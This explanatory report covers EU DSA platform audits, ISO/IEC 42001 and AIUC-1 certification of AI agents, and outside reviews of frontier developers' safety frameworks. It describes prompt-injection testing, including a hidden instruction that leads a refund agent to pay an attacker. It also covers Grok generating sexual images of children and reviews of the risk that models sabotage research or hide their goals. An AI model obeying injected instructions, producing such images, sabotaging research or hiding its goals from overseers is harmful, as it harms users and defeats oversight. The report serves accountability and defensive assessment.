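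Professional standards give accountants a reason to use numerical benchmarks. BDO followed ISAE 3000, which requires criteria that assessors can apply consistently. Auditors will agree on whether someone reached seven violations, even though lawyers may disagree about what "frequently" means. The audit opinion then depends on the number chosen, and BDO acknowledged that different acceptable benchmarks "can result in materially different measurements".

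FTI sometimes set its own standard. To test whether X's terms of service were in "clear, plain, intelligible" language, it ran readability tests and disclosed the benchmark it used. Another auditor might have chosen a different test or pass mark, but readers could at least see FTI's choice and dispute it. Holznagel compares such differences between auditors to those between lower courts and considers them an advantage, because several parties' interpretations can help build a consensus on what the law requires.

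Auditors also narrowed what their conclusions covered. EY stated in the YouTube report that it gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", because algorithms may be biased or fail to work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements for TikTok and LinkedIn. Holznagel sees unreliable algorithms as a reason to test more. The Commission's rules require tests of algorithms only where the auditor has reasonable doubts, but he thinks researchers, journalists and whistleblowers have given auditors plenty of reasons for doubt.

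A platform can also narrow the audit's scope by leaving something out of its risk assessment. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, the AI chatbot built into the service, as a potential risk. In late 2025 and early 2026, users had Grok alter photos of real people, and it produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children. One of X's reports had classed the spread of such material as a "low risk item". The Commission's rules require auditors to check whether a platform has identified its risks appropriately, so an auditor could have objected to the omission, but BDO gave no conclusion on X's risk assessment in 2025.

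### Silence during investigations

BDO withheld that conclusion because the Commission was already investigating X. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases. EY withheld 14 conclusions on Facebook and KPMG withheld six on TikTok for the same reason.

The firms argue that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. BDO wrote that it had not obtained enough documentation of the reasons or criteria behind the proceedings to identify all the risks or design suitable tests. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts a clear opinion.

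Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 allows an auditor to skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it. The auditors could not blame the platforms either, since EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. The auditors' best legal support is the Commission's rule on conclusions that they cannot reach with reasonable assurance. But that rule assumes the auditor tried to get the evidence, and FTI did reach conclusions on X's risk duties while the Commission was investigating them.

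Auditors also differed in how they formed an overall opinion when they had withheld some conclusions. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because it had withheld ten conclusions, although it had reached no negative conclusion on any duty. This does not fit the Commission's rules, under which an overall opinion is negative only if at least one conclusion is negative. EY also withheld conclusions for Facebook and Instagram, but gave no overall opinion.

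A company's summary can also omit gaps like these. MSPoweruser's *Meta's DSA compliance reached "90%" across 54 evaluated sub-articles* repeated Meta's figure for the 2024 audit. Duties on which EY withheld a conclusion presumably do not count as "evaluated", so they could not lower the percentage.

X refused to carry out the systemic risk recommendations of its first auditor, FTI, citing the Commission's open investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second. The DSA allows such changes, and EU rules for some other audits require rotation, but FTI had judged whether X met its systemic risk duties, while BDO's industry group advised against making that judgment.

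### Audit opinions beside the Commission's decisions

By early December 2026, the Commission had issued 20 preliminary findings of a breach and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*. Most of these cases have no audit conclusion to compare with the Commission's position.

| Company and subject | Audit conclusion | Commission's position |
|---|---|---|
| X, public library of advertisements | BDO 2025: withheld | Breach, part of a €120 million fine in December 2025 |
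| X, assessing and mitigating systemic risk | FTI 2024: negative on both. BDO 2025: withheld | Investigation opened in December 2023, no fine so far |
| Meta, reporting of illegal content | EY 2024: withheld on several duties | Preliminary breach in October 2025, commitments from Meta in November 2026 |
| Meta, addictive design | EY 2024: withheld on risk assessment and mitigation | Preliminary breach in July 2026 |
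| Meta and TikTok, data for researchers | EY and KPMG 2024: withheld | Preliminary breach |
| AliExpress, illegal and unsafe products | KPMG 2024: withheld on risk assessment and mitigation | €550 million fine |
| Temu, risk assessment | No report published by December 2025 | €200 million fine in May 2026 |

FTI's opinion on X comes closest to matching the Commission's view. The Commission suspected that X had neglected its risk duties, and FTI concluded that it had. The Commission has not decided the matter, so both the suspicion and the conclusion may be wrong.

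An auditor could most easily have reached a conclusion about Meta's system for reporting illegal content. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* quotes the Commission's finding that a report used to take 11 to 20 clicks. Meta also warned users to consult a lawyer before reporting. EY could have counted the clicks without seeing the Commission's file, but it would still have had to judge how many were too many, and it had agreed not to interpret the law.

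The addictive-design case would have been harder for an auditor. Duffy (2026), in *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds*, reported the Commission's preliminary view that Meta failed to consider the risks of autoplay and endless scrolling, and disregarded information about how much time teenagers spend on its apps at night. Meta disputes this view. An auditor with full access could have found the same information. In the 2025 audit round, only one platform received a negative conclusion on manipulative design, partly because of endless scrolling.

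Auditors and regulators may also come to disagree about recommender systems. The auditors gave no negative conclusions on the recommender system duties in 2025. In May 2026 the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened two investigations into whether Meta's design discourages people from choosing a feed that doesn't rely on profiling (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). Holznagel had noted that campaigners were already complaining about Meta's version of this option, which did not stay selected, and that EY's 2024 reports did not mention the problem.

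### Where outside benchmarks are coming from

Holznagel wants the Commission to act against weak audits, either by treating them as a breach of Article 37 or by questioning whether the auditors are qualified. According to Albert, the Commission had not formally responded to auditors withholding conclusions by December 2025. On December 4, 2026, the Commission opened an evaluation of the whole DSA, which it aims to finish by November 2027. *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (The Brussels Times, 2026) does not list the audits among the evaluation's topics.

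The Commission has been more active in supplying benchmarks. Its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors treat a user's own statement of age as insufficient and call for age verification where the content is high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, but Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with them. A code of conduct on disinformation has become a risk mitigation benchmark for its signatories, and auditors check signatories against the code from the third round of audits on.

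Enforcement cases are clarifying some of what "effective" means. In November 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding against Temu, the Chinese online marketplace, over illegal products. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the Commission objected that Temu rarely required safety test reports, often didn't read them, and did not increase inspections as its listings grew. The Commission also objected that Temu penalised single stores, so a trader with several could keep selling. If the Commission confirms these findings, an auditor could test another marketplace on each point without asking its management to define "effective".

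In October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to remedy some earlier violations, on condition that an independent auditor checks how the company carries it out, according to Fakti.bg's *EC*. The Commission itself will decide whether the measures reduce the risk to consumers.

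## Certificates against published AI standards: ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

AI companies can already hire an outside firm to check them against a published standard. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. AIUC-1, which a start-up launched in 2025, covers individual AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks such as answering customers or writing code.

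A standard written by outsiders prevents management from setting its own audit criteria only if it specifies the criteria that matter. Outsiders wrote both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, but a standard can require a company to have a limit on risk and still let the company choose the limit.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, like ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. It requires organizations to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, conduct internal audits and management reviews, and correct faults, but it sets no limits on what an AI system may do.

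An organisation that wants to conform makes most of the important decisions itself:

1. It decides which activities and AI systems the management system covers.
2. It sets its own AI objectives, and the risk criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks.
3. It assesses the risks against those criteria. It must also assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society.
4. It picks controls to treat the risks and compares them with Annex A, a list of 38 controls on matters such as data quality and documentation. In a "statement of applicability", it records which of these controls it uses and justifies each inclusion and exclusion.

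Annex A is mainly a checklist to keep organisations from overlooking controls they need. An organisation may leave out a control that its own risk assessment doesn't call for, and may add others. An auditor can object to a missing risk assessment or internal audit, or to a control excluded without good reason.

### How a certificate differs from an assurance opinion

Certification bodies, rather than ISO, issue the certificates, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers' competence. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to the accounting firm Sensiba. The security assessment firm Schellman was the first to receive one. According to *AARC 360 Earns ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification Body Status* (2026), accreditation also allowed AARC-360, an accounting firm that performs SOC 2 examinations,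 to certify AI management systems. One firm may therefore give a customer two quite different documents, a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

The certification auditor first reads the organisation's documents, then visits to check whether staff follow them. The organisation must correct any major failure to conform before it gets the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

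| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Reasonable-assurance report on controls |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The management system conforms to the standard | The controls met the stated criteria in all material respects |
| Time | Valid for up to three years, subject to yearly audits | Usually a past period |
| What customers see | Usually a short certificate that states the scope | The opinion and, in a SOC 2 Type 2 report, the tests and exceptions |
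| Oversight of the assessor | An accreditation body | Professional regulation and peer review |

The certificate omits most of what a careful reader of a SOC 2 report would look for. Two organisations' certificates may look the same even if one auditor found a dozen minor faults and the other found none.

*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) illustrates a second limit with a company that has excellent AI governance documents but uses a hiring model that produces biased results. A management-system audit would not catch the bias, but an assessor who tested the model against suitable criteria might. Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells audits of AI systems and so benefits from this distinction, but the standard's text supports it.

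### Two developers with different limits

Suppose developers A and B both worry that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. Each runs the same harmless laboratory exercise with two groups of novices. One group uses the model and the other uses only internet search. "Uplift" is the success rate of the group with the model divided by that of the other group.

Developer A will not release a model with an uplift above 1.1, while Developer B's limit is 2. If both build models with an uplift of 1.8, A holds its model back and B releases its model.

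Both can earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Each has written risk criteria, assessed the risk, considered the effects on society and kept records showing that the release decision followed its own rule. The auditor would object if B had released a model that scored 2.3, or had never run the exercise.

If N people a year try to make the pathogen and a share p would succeed without the model, an uplift of u adds N × p × (u − 1) successes. The added risk is 0.1 × N × p at A's limit and N × p at B's, which is ten times as much whatever N and p are.

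An auditor who finds B's limit reckless has little in the standard to cite. The organisation must consider the law and the people its AI affects, so a statutory limit of 1.5 would make B's rule hard to defend. Without a statutory limit, the auditor is in the same position as the SOC 2 assessor who tested software releases against management's lenient score of 80. B could also avoid the question by certifying only its customer-support product and leaving the frontier model out of scope.

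### Which developers hold one

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system. Other certificates are narrower. Amazon's certificate, from November 2024, named four cloud services. One was Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. In March 2025, Microsoft announced a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that then relied mainly on OpenAI's models. The certificate covers Microsoft's management of the assistant, so it gives little information about how OpenAI trained or tested those models.

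Anthropic's certificate is the most relevant of the three to frontier risk, because the company trains the models itself. It shows that an accredited body found that Anthropic's management system conforms to the standard. It is not an opinion on whether Anthropic's limits on severe risks are strict enough, and it does not show how closely the auditor examined the company's published safety framework, if at all.

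### AIUC-1 and its tests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote AIUC-1 to cover what agents do as well as what companies write about them. The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop AIUC-1, describes how a company gets certified. AIUC staff first help the client close gaps, for example by updating its policies. AIUC then attacks the working product to test for invented answers, leaked data, unsafe use of tools, harmful output and "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. An audit follows.

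Schellman (2026), the first auditor AIUC authorised, says the tests involve thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. Schellman collects audit evidence and writes the detailed report, while AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a similar role for BSI, which audits the client's policies and operational controls. According to Sensiba (2026), another authorised firm, auditors also review production code, settings and logs. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

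If a shop's AI customer-service agent can issue refunds, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would ask whether the shop had assessed the risk of fraudulent refunds and followed its own plan. AIUC's testers could send the agent a complaint with a hidden instruction to refund someone else's order to the attacker. If the agent issues the refund, the test has found a fault, even if the shop's paperwork is good. In this respect, AIUC-1 leaves less to management's discretion than ISO/IEC 42001 does.

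Management still decides what to submit. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor chooses the agent, the tools it can use and the setting in which it runs. KPMG announced that its US firm had obtained AIUC-1 certification for an AI capability, but that certification isn't evidence about the firm's other AI tools. A vendor might also replace the model behind its agent the week after a quarterly test, almost three months before the next one.

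Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some safety and society requirements. For those, a buyer has to read the report to find out whether anyone tested anything.

### Who wrote AIUC-1 and who pays

AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Security chiefs from large companies advise it. Schellman counted more than 60 of them in February 2026, and KPMG later announced more than 250. These advisers buy AI products, so they have some reason to want demanding tests.

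AIUC's interests are more mixed. Fortune (2025) reported that it had raised $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic, and AIUC describes its founders as experts from Anthropic. Vendors pay for their assessments. AIUC writes the standard, helps clients prepare, tests them, certifies them and sells insurance for their agents. It also accredits the auditors, and it watched Sensiba audit Cresta, which sells an AI platform for customer service, before Sensiba received full accreditation.

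ISO certification separates more of these roles than AIUC-1 does. International rules bar a certification body from advising a client on the management system it certifies, and the organisation that accredits the certification body did not write the standard. Under AIUC-1, the company that helps a client fix its policies also decides whether the client gets a certificate.

Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings, where companies paid the agencies that rated their debt, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes damage. That argument is reasonable for frequent, moderate losses, such as a shop's fraudulent refunds, but weaker for rare disasters. Insurance policies have limits, so an insurer bears only part of a very large loss, and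 it may collect premiums for years before one occurs.

### The AICPA's joint offering

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. The two organisations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA's magazine, Journal of Accountancy, reports that the offering is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027.

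Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, called it a "promising step" but added that stronger methods cannot guarantee credible results without competent and independent assessors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells both SOC 2 examinations and AIUC-1 audits, so it stands to gain from the offering.

Combining a SOC 2 report with an AIUC-1 certificate fills a gap in each. SOC 2 criteria do not specifically address prompt injection, and an AIUC-1 certificate alone lacks the accounting profession's independence rules and peer review. But readers need to check what the accountant's opinion covers. If it covers only the SOC 2 criteria, the certificate is a separate document from a separate organisation. If it also covers AIUC-1's requirements, the accountant must be satisfied that those are suitable criteria.

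AIUC-1 may not be presumed suitable, as established criteria are, because that presumption usually depends on public consultation. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, which helps it keep up with new attacks but leaves little time for consultation. The AICPA, by contrast, is taking comments until mid-January 2027 on changes to its SOC 2 criteria. AIUC's partnership with the AICPA makes the standard more credible, but an accountant may still have to assess the suitability of each requirement.

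### What each standard fixes

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages AI | A particular agent |
| Scope | The organisation chooses | The vendor chooses |
| Process | The standard sets it | The standard sets part of it |
| Tests of the AI system | The organisation chooses | AIUC chooses and runs them |
| Pass mark | The organisation decides what risk is acceptable | AIUC decides whether to certify |
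| Who accredits auditors | Separate accreditation bodies | AIUC |

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a way to assess process and behaviour together. It classes ISO/IEC 42001 as guidance that organisations use mainly to govern themselves. In its alternative, outside assessors interview everyone from managers to affected people, examine data, models and results, and grade each stage of the work against a rubric of good practice. The researchers tried this method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing. It identified specific problems in both, though they describe the evidence as early. Under this method, outsiders set the benchmark, but neither trial involved a frontier model or a catastrophic risk.

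### What the certificates say about catastrophic risk

ISO/IEC 42001 can cover catastrophic risk if the developer puts its frontier models in scope and lists that risk in its risk assessment. The certificate then supports the claim that the developer has a working process for managing the risk, but it reveals little about the risk itself, as the example of A and B shows.

AIUC-1 addresses misuse for cyberattacks and weapons in its requirements on society, one of the two areas where Zeltser says documents may be enough. Even where AIUC tests an agent, the number of tests limits what the results can show. If an agent resists 3,000 randomly chosen attacks, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%, by the same formula that applies to clean SOC 2 samples. At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 1,000 successes. A shop could absorb 1,000 bad refunds, but one success might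 be too many if the attacker wants help with a pathogen. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the bound would apply to real attacks only if they resembled the simulated ones, and attackers have good reason to use different methods.

Brown lists questions that assurance standards have not settled, such as how many runs of a model make a sufficient sample and what counts as a material error when the same prompt can produce different answers. He thinks the accounting profession's rules on independence, evidence and reporting are ready for AI, and that the main obstacle is the lack of suitable criteria for how AI systems behave.

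Both certificates also leave out much of what makes a frontier developer risky. AIUC-1 assesses products that businesses buy. It does not cover whether the developer of the underlying model could stop thieves from copying it, or whether a model used only internally could sabotage the developer's research.

### European standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act could eventually supply stronger benchmarks. European standards bodies write "harmonised" standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 was not written for this purpose. A company can conform to it by pursuing its own objectives, whereas the Act's requirements protect health, safety and fundamental rights regardless of those objectives.

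The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the first set of standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. They released a draft quality management standard, prEN 18286, for public comment that October. In May 2026 Brown wrote that they were still developing standards for technical claims about AI systems, and that this would take time.

Those standards mainly concern "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can instead follow a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The code requires them to write a safety framework and justify the levels of risk they accept, but it lets them propose those levels themselves.

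## Checking whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework

Developers that follow the EU's code of practice have to write a safety framework, but many had already published one voluntarily. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) lists 12 companies that had done so by May 2025. Each company wrote its own framework and can change it.

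### What a safety framework contains

Safety frameworks mostly deal with catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. They usually set capability thresholds, commit the developer to safeguards and state who makes decisions. The latest version of Anthropic's framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8.

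A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic sets one at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For models past that threshold, it promises to maintain or improve a list of safeguards, including classifiers (programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), rewards for people who report ways around the classifiers, and security measures against theft of the model.

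Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The assessment needs their approval only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so management both writes and interprets the criteria.

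### Compliance and adequacy

In the earlier example about help with pathogens, Developer B would pass a compliance review because it ran its tests and kept to its own uplift limit of 2. An adequacy review would assess whether that limit and the way B applies it are enough to control the risk.

Homewood and colleagues avoid the word "audit" because audits usually follow more formal procedures and give more assurance than the reviews they propose. The reviewer need not be an accountant. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms high for compliance experience and for handling sensitive information, but low for knowledge of frontier AI. They rate evaluation organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, high for knowledge of frontier AI but low for the other two. They suggest that an ambitious developer hire one reviewer of each kind.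 One of the co-authors works at METR, which could gain from being hired for these reviews.

Checking whether a developer follows its safety framework should be easier than judging whether the framework is adequate, because the benchmark already exists. But the reviewer first has to turn the framework's sentences into testable criteria.

### Three ways to grade a promise

Homewood and colleagues describe three methods a reviewer could use to grade how well a developer has kept a promise to forecast when its models will reach a capability threshold.

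The method that takes the least work is to grade the framework's sentence as written, either pass or fail or on a scale such as "compliant", "partially compliant" and "noncompliant". Readers can easily match the results to the framework. However, if the sentence calls for forecasts, one reviewer might pass a developer that wrote a single forecast in an afternoon, and another might fail it.

A reviewer can also test the controls behind a promise, as in a SOC 2 examination. The developer, or a firm it hires, states the promise's objective and lists the controls that serve it. For forecasting, the controls might require a named employee to file a forecast every quarter and executives to discuss it. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls for each objective and reports any deviations.

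The paper illustrates this method with a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. The objective is to keep the safety case accurate after release, and the five controls include two designated monitors and a quarterly review of threats. A developer could have all five controls in place and still have an inaccurate safety case.

The most elaborate method rates the maturity of the process on a five-level scale. At level 1, the developer does little or no forecasting. At level 3, a common target, it forecasts consistently and fully uses the results in its preparedness decisions. At level 5, its forecasts are consistently as accurate as those of the best human forecasters.

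| Method | What management writes | What the reviewer reports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grading | The promise | Whether the developer kept it | Reviewers may read the same words differently |
| Controls | The promise, usually the objective and the controls | Which controls were in place, and any deviations | Controls can all work without achieving the objective |
| Process maturity | The promise, usually the levels and the target | The level reached, compared with the target | High cost, and a focus on process over results |

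Homewood and colleagues recommend direct grading for a minimal first review and controls for a more thorough one. They think maturity ratings probably go beyond a compliance review, because the developer has to define several levels of performance rather than one. The more elaborate methods should make reviewers' results more consistent, but they also let management write more of the criteria.

### One commitment, step by step

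A model can do harm before its developer releases it, for example by sabotaging the research it helps with. Anthropic therefore promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used only by its own staff could pose risks that "significantly exceed" those of every model it has publicly analysed. The promise covers risks from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and from automated research.

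This promise is easier to test than most because it includes a deadline and a public document. The hypothetical controls and results below show how a reviewer might test it.

| Step | Evidence | **Management's choice that decides the result** |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: publish an analysis within 30 days of the determination | The policy's text | **The clock starts when Anthropic makes its determination, not when staff start using the model** |
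| Control 1: staff enter each model in a register on its first day of internal use | The register, compared with access logs and records of computing use; interviews with researchers | **What counts as internal deployment, such as whether a trial by ten researchers does** |
| Control 2: the Responsible Scaling Officer signs a dated decision on each registered model | Every decision, with the test results and staff comments behind it | **What "significantly exceed" means, and how soon the officer must decide** |
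| Control 3: a named manager publishes the analysis on time | The decision date and the publication date; the analysis itself | **How much the analysis must contain, and what Anthropic may redact** |

Suppose the reviewer finds five models in the register and a sixth, used by 40 researchers, in the access logs. The officer decided that four of the registered models did not need an analysis. The officer decided that the fifth did need one 75 days after staff started using it, and Anthropic published the analysis 28 days after that decision.

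The reviewer might report that Anthropic kept its promise for the one model Anthropic judged to be significantly riskier, since 28 days is within the limit. The missing sixth model is an exception to control 1, and the reviewer cannot confirm that that model needed no analysis. The public learned about the fifth model's risks 103 days after staff started using it. The policy sets no deadline for the step that took 75 days, so that wait counts as an exception only if management wrote a deadline into control 2.

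Even if the reviewer thinks one of the four "no" decisions was wrong, a compliance review can establish only whether the officer made a decision, gave reasons and considered the evidence. To overrule the officer, the reviewer would need a definition of "significantly", which Anthropic has not provided.

### Promises that are hard to test

Many promises are much vaguer than this one. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic said it "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions on its assessments. It could comply without ever consulting an expert. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework, from 2023, as "speculative". Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional clauses with "if-then" commitments, which specify what event triggers what action. Until developers do so, reviewers can report that they cannot determine compliance, which is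 more useful than a pass because it tells readers which promises commit the developer to little.

An if-then commitment is also hard to check if its condition never arises. Anthropic has promised to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If this never happens, a reviewer has nothing to sample, like an assessor testing a breach-notification procedure in a year without a breach. The reviewer can still examine how Anthropic concluded that the condition had not arisen. Another option is to use drills, such as the "regular safety drills" that the chipmaker NVIDIA promises, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). A drill can show that staff know the procedure, but not whether executives would halt a profitable model.

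Even commitments that apply may be carried out only a few times a year. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, its overall assessment of the risks from its models, every three to six months, so a yearly review would cover two to four reports. The reviewer can read them all, which removes the sampling error that affects SOC 2 reports, but so few cases are weak evidence of future compliance. By the formula for clean samples, four faultless reports are compatible with an underlying failure rate of up to 53%.

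A clear promise may also rely on a method that nobody has shown to work. Anthropic promises that, once its models can automate research, its alignment assessments will "meaningfully" use interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. A reviewer can confirm that researchers ran the interpretability tests, but has little basis for an opinion on the control's design because nobody knows how often such tests would miss a model that conceals its goals.

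Test methods can also stop being informative. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's clearest capability tests no longer register gains because the models already do so well on them. Staff could therefore run such a test before every release and learn nothing new.

### Frameworks that change between reviews

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. A yearly review would have to apply each version to the weeks it was in force.

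Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from models that could "significantly help" people trying to develop them to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report states that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant groups but do not meet the new threshold. A reviewer who applied the old wording to the same facts might have concluded that the models had crossed the threshold.

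Anthropic says the new wording more closely tracks the threat it is worried about. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls expert substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He expects any leading developer to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that developers must be able to loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never write strict ones, but he wants a higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event.

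Anthropic publishes a change log, so a reviewer can at least see what changed. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind weakened some commitments in 2025 without a clear justification. In February that year, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August it had changed the wording to "we may notify" them. Failing to notify them in such a case would violate the February version but not the August one.

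### What outsiders have reviewed at Anthropic

By May 2025, Anthropic had promised to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The promise is still in version 3.4 of its policy, which limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the result, and the company does not appear to have done so. Outsiders would learn more from even the least transparent public option that Homewood and colleagues describe, a statement that a review took place.

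Anthropic completely rewrote its safety framework in version 3.0, released in February 2026. The company no longer promises to pause development regardless of what competitors do, and it explained its reasons at length. The new version also introduced Risk Reports and outside review of them. The reviewers judge whether a report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, say where they disagree, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. This is closer to an adequacy review, although the reviewers examine Anthropic's analysis rather than its choice of thresholds.

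A review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this "a very high bar".
- Its public version is "significantly redacted", so that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that it is.

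Since version 3.2 (April 2026), the Trust has also been able to request a review, and it approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Reviewing organisations must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their success should not depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies.

It is unclear whether the first condition has been met. In November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The review rule depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, so Anthropic may still have to decide whether any existing model has done so.

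Most of the published outside reviews came from METR, and Anthropic appears to have sought them voluntarily. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was very low. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, after seeing an unredacted copy. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but could use more analysis in places.

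METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed one section of Anthropic's first Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) judged the survey to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

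A compliance review might well have passed the same section, because Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report to set out evidence, reasoning and a conclusion, and this one did. METR found the weakness because it asked whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

When Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August, the Trust had not requested an outside review. Anthropic had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, compare the draft with internal documents. According to The Next Web, this took 24 minutes, and the model's output criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticism, but a developer's own model is not an independent reviewer. METR later reviewed the August report and said in November that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research.

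### What other developers promise

G42, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made quite different promises about outside review in their 2025 frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, scored those promises in a wider study of 12 frameworks.

| Company | Outside review promised in 2025 | Score for that promise | Score for the whole framework |
|---|---|---|---|
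| G42 | Yearly audit of compliance with the framework | 90% | 24% |
| Anthropic | Roughly yearly review of procedural compliance | 75% | 34% |
| OpenAI | Outside checks of security controls and safeguards, but not of compliance with the framework | 50% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Possible use of outside experts | 10% | 20% |

G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, made the strongest promise, but that doesn't show that an audit took place. SaferAI also has an interest in the result because it helped write G42's framework. The testing OpenAI promised may be more informative on some points than a compliance review, since outsiders who attack a safeguard learn whether it works, though not whether OpenAI followed its rules on when to apply it.

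METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it assesses the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally, not whether the companies follow their own safety frameworks.

### Scoring the frameworks themselves

Stelling and colleagues graded each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the process, with equal weight for each of the four areas. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, and gave "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

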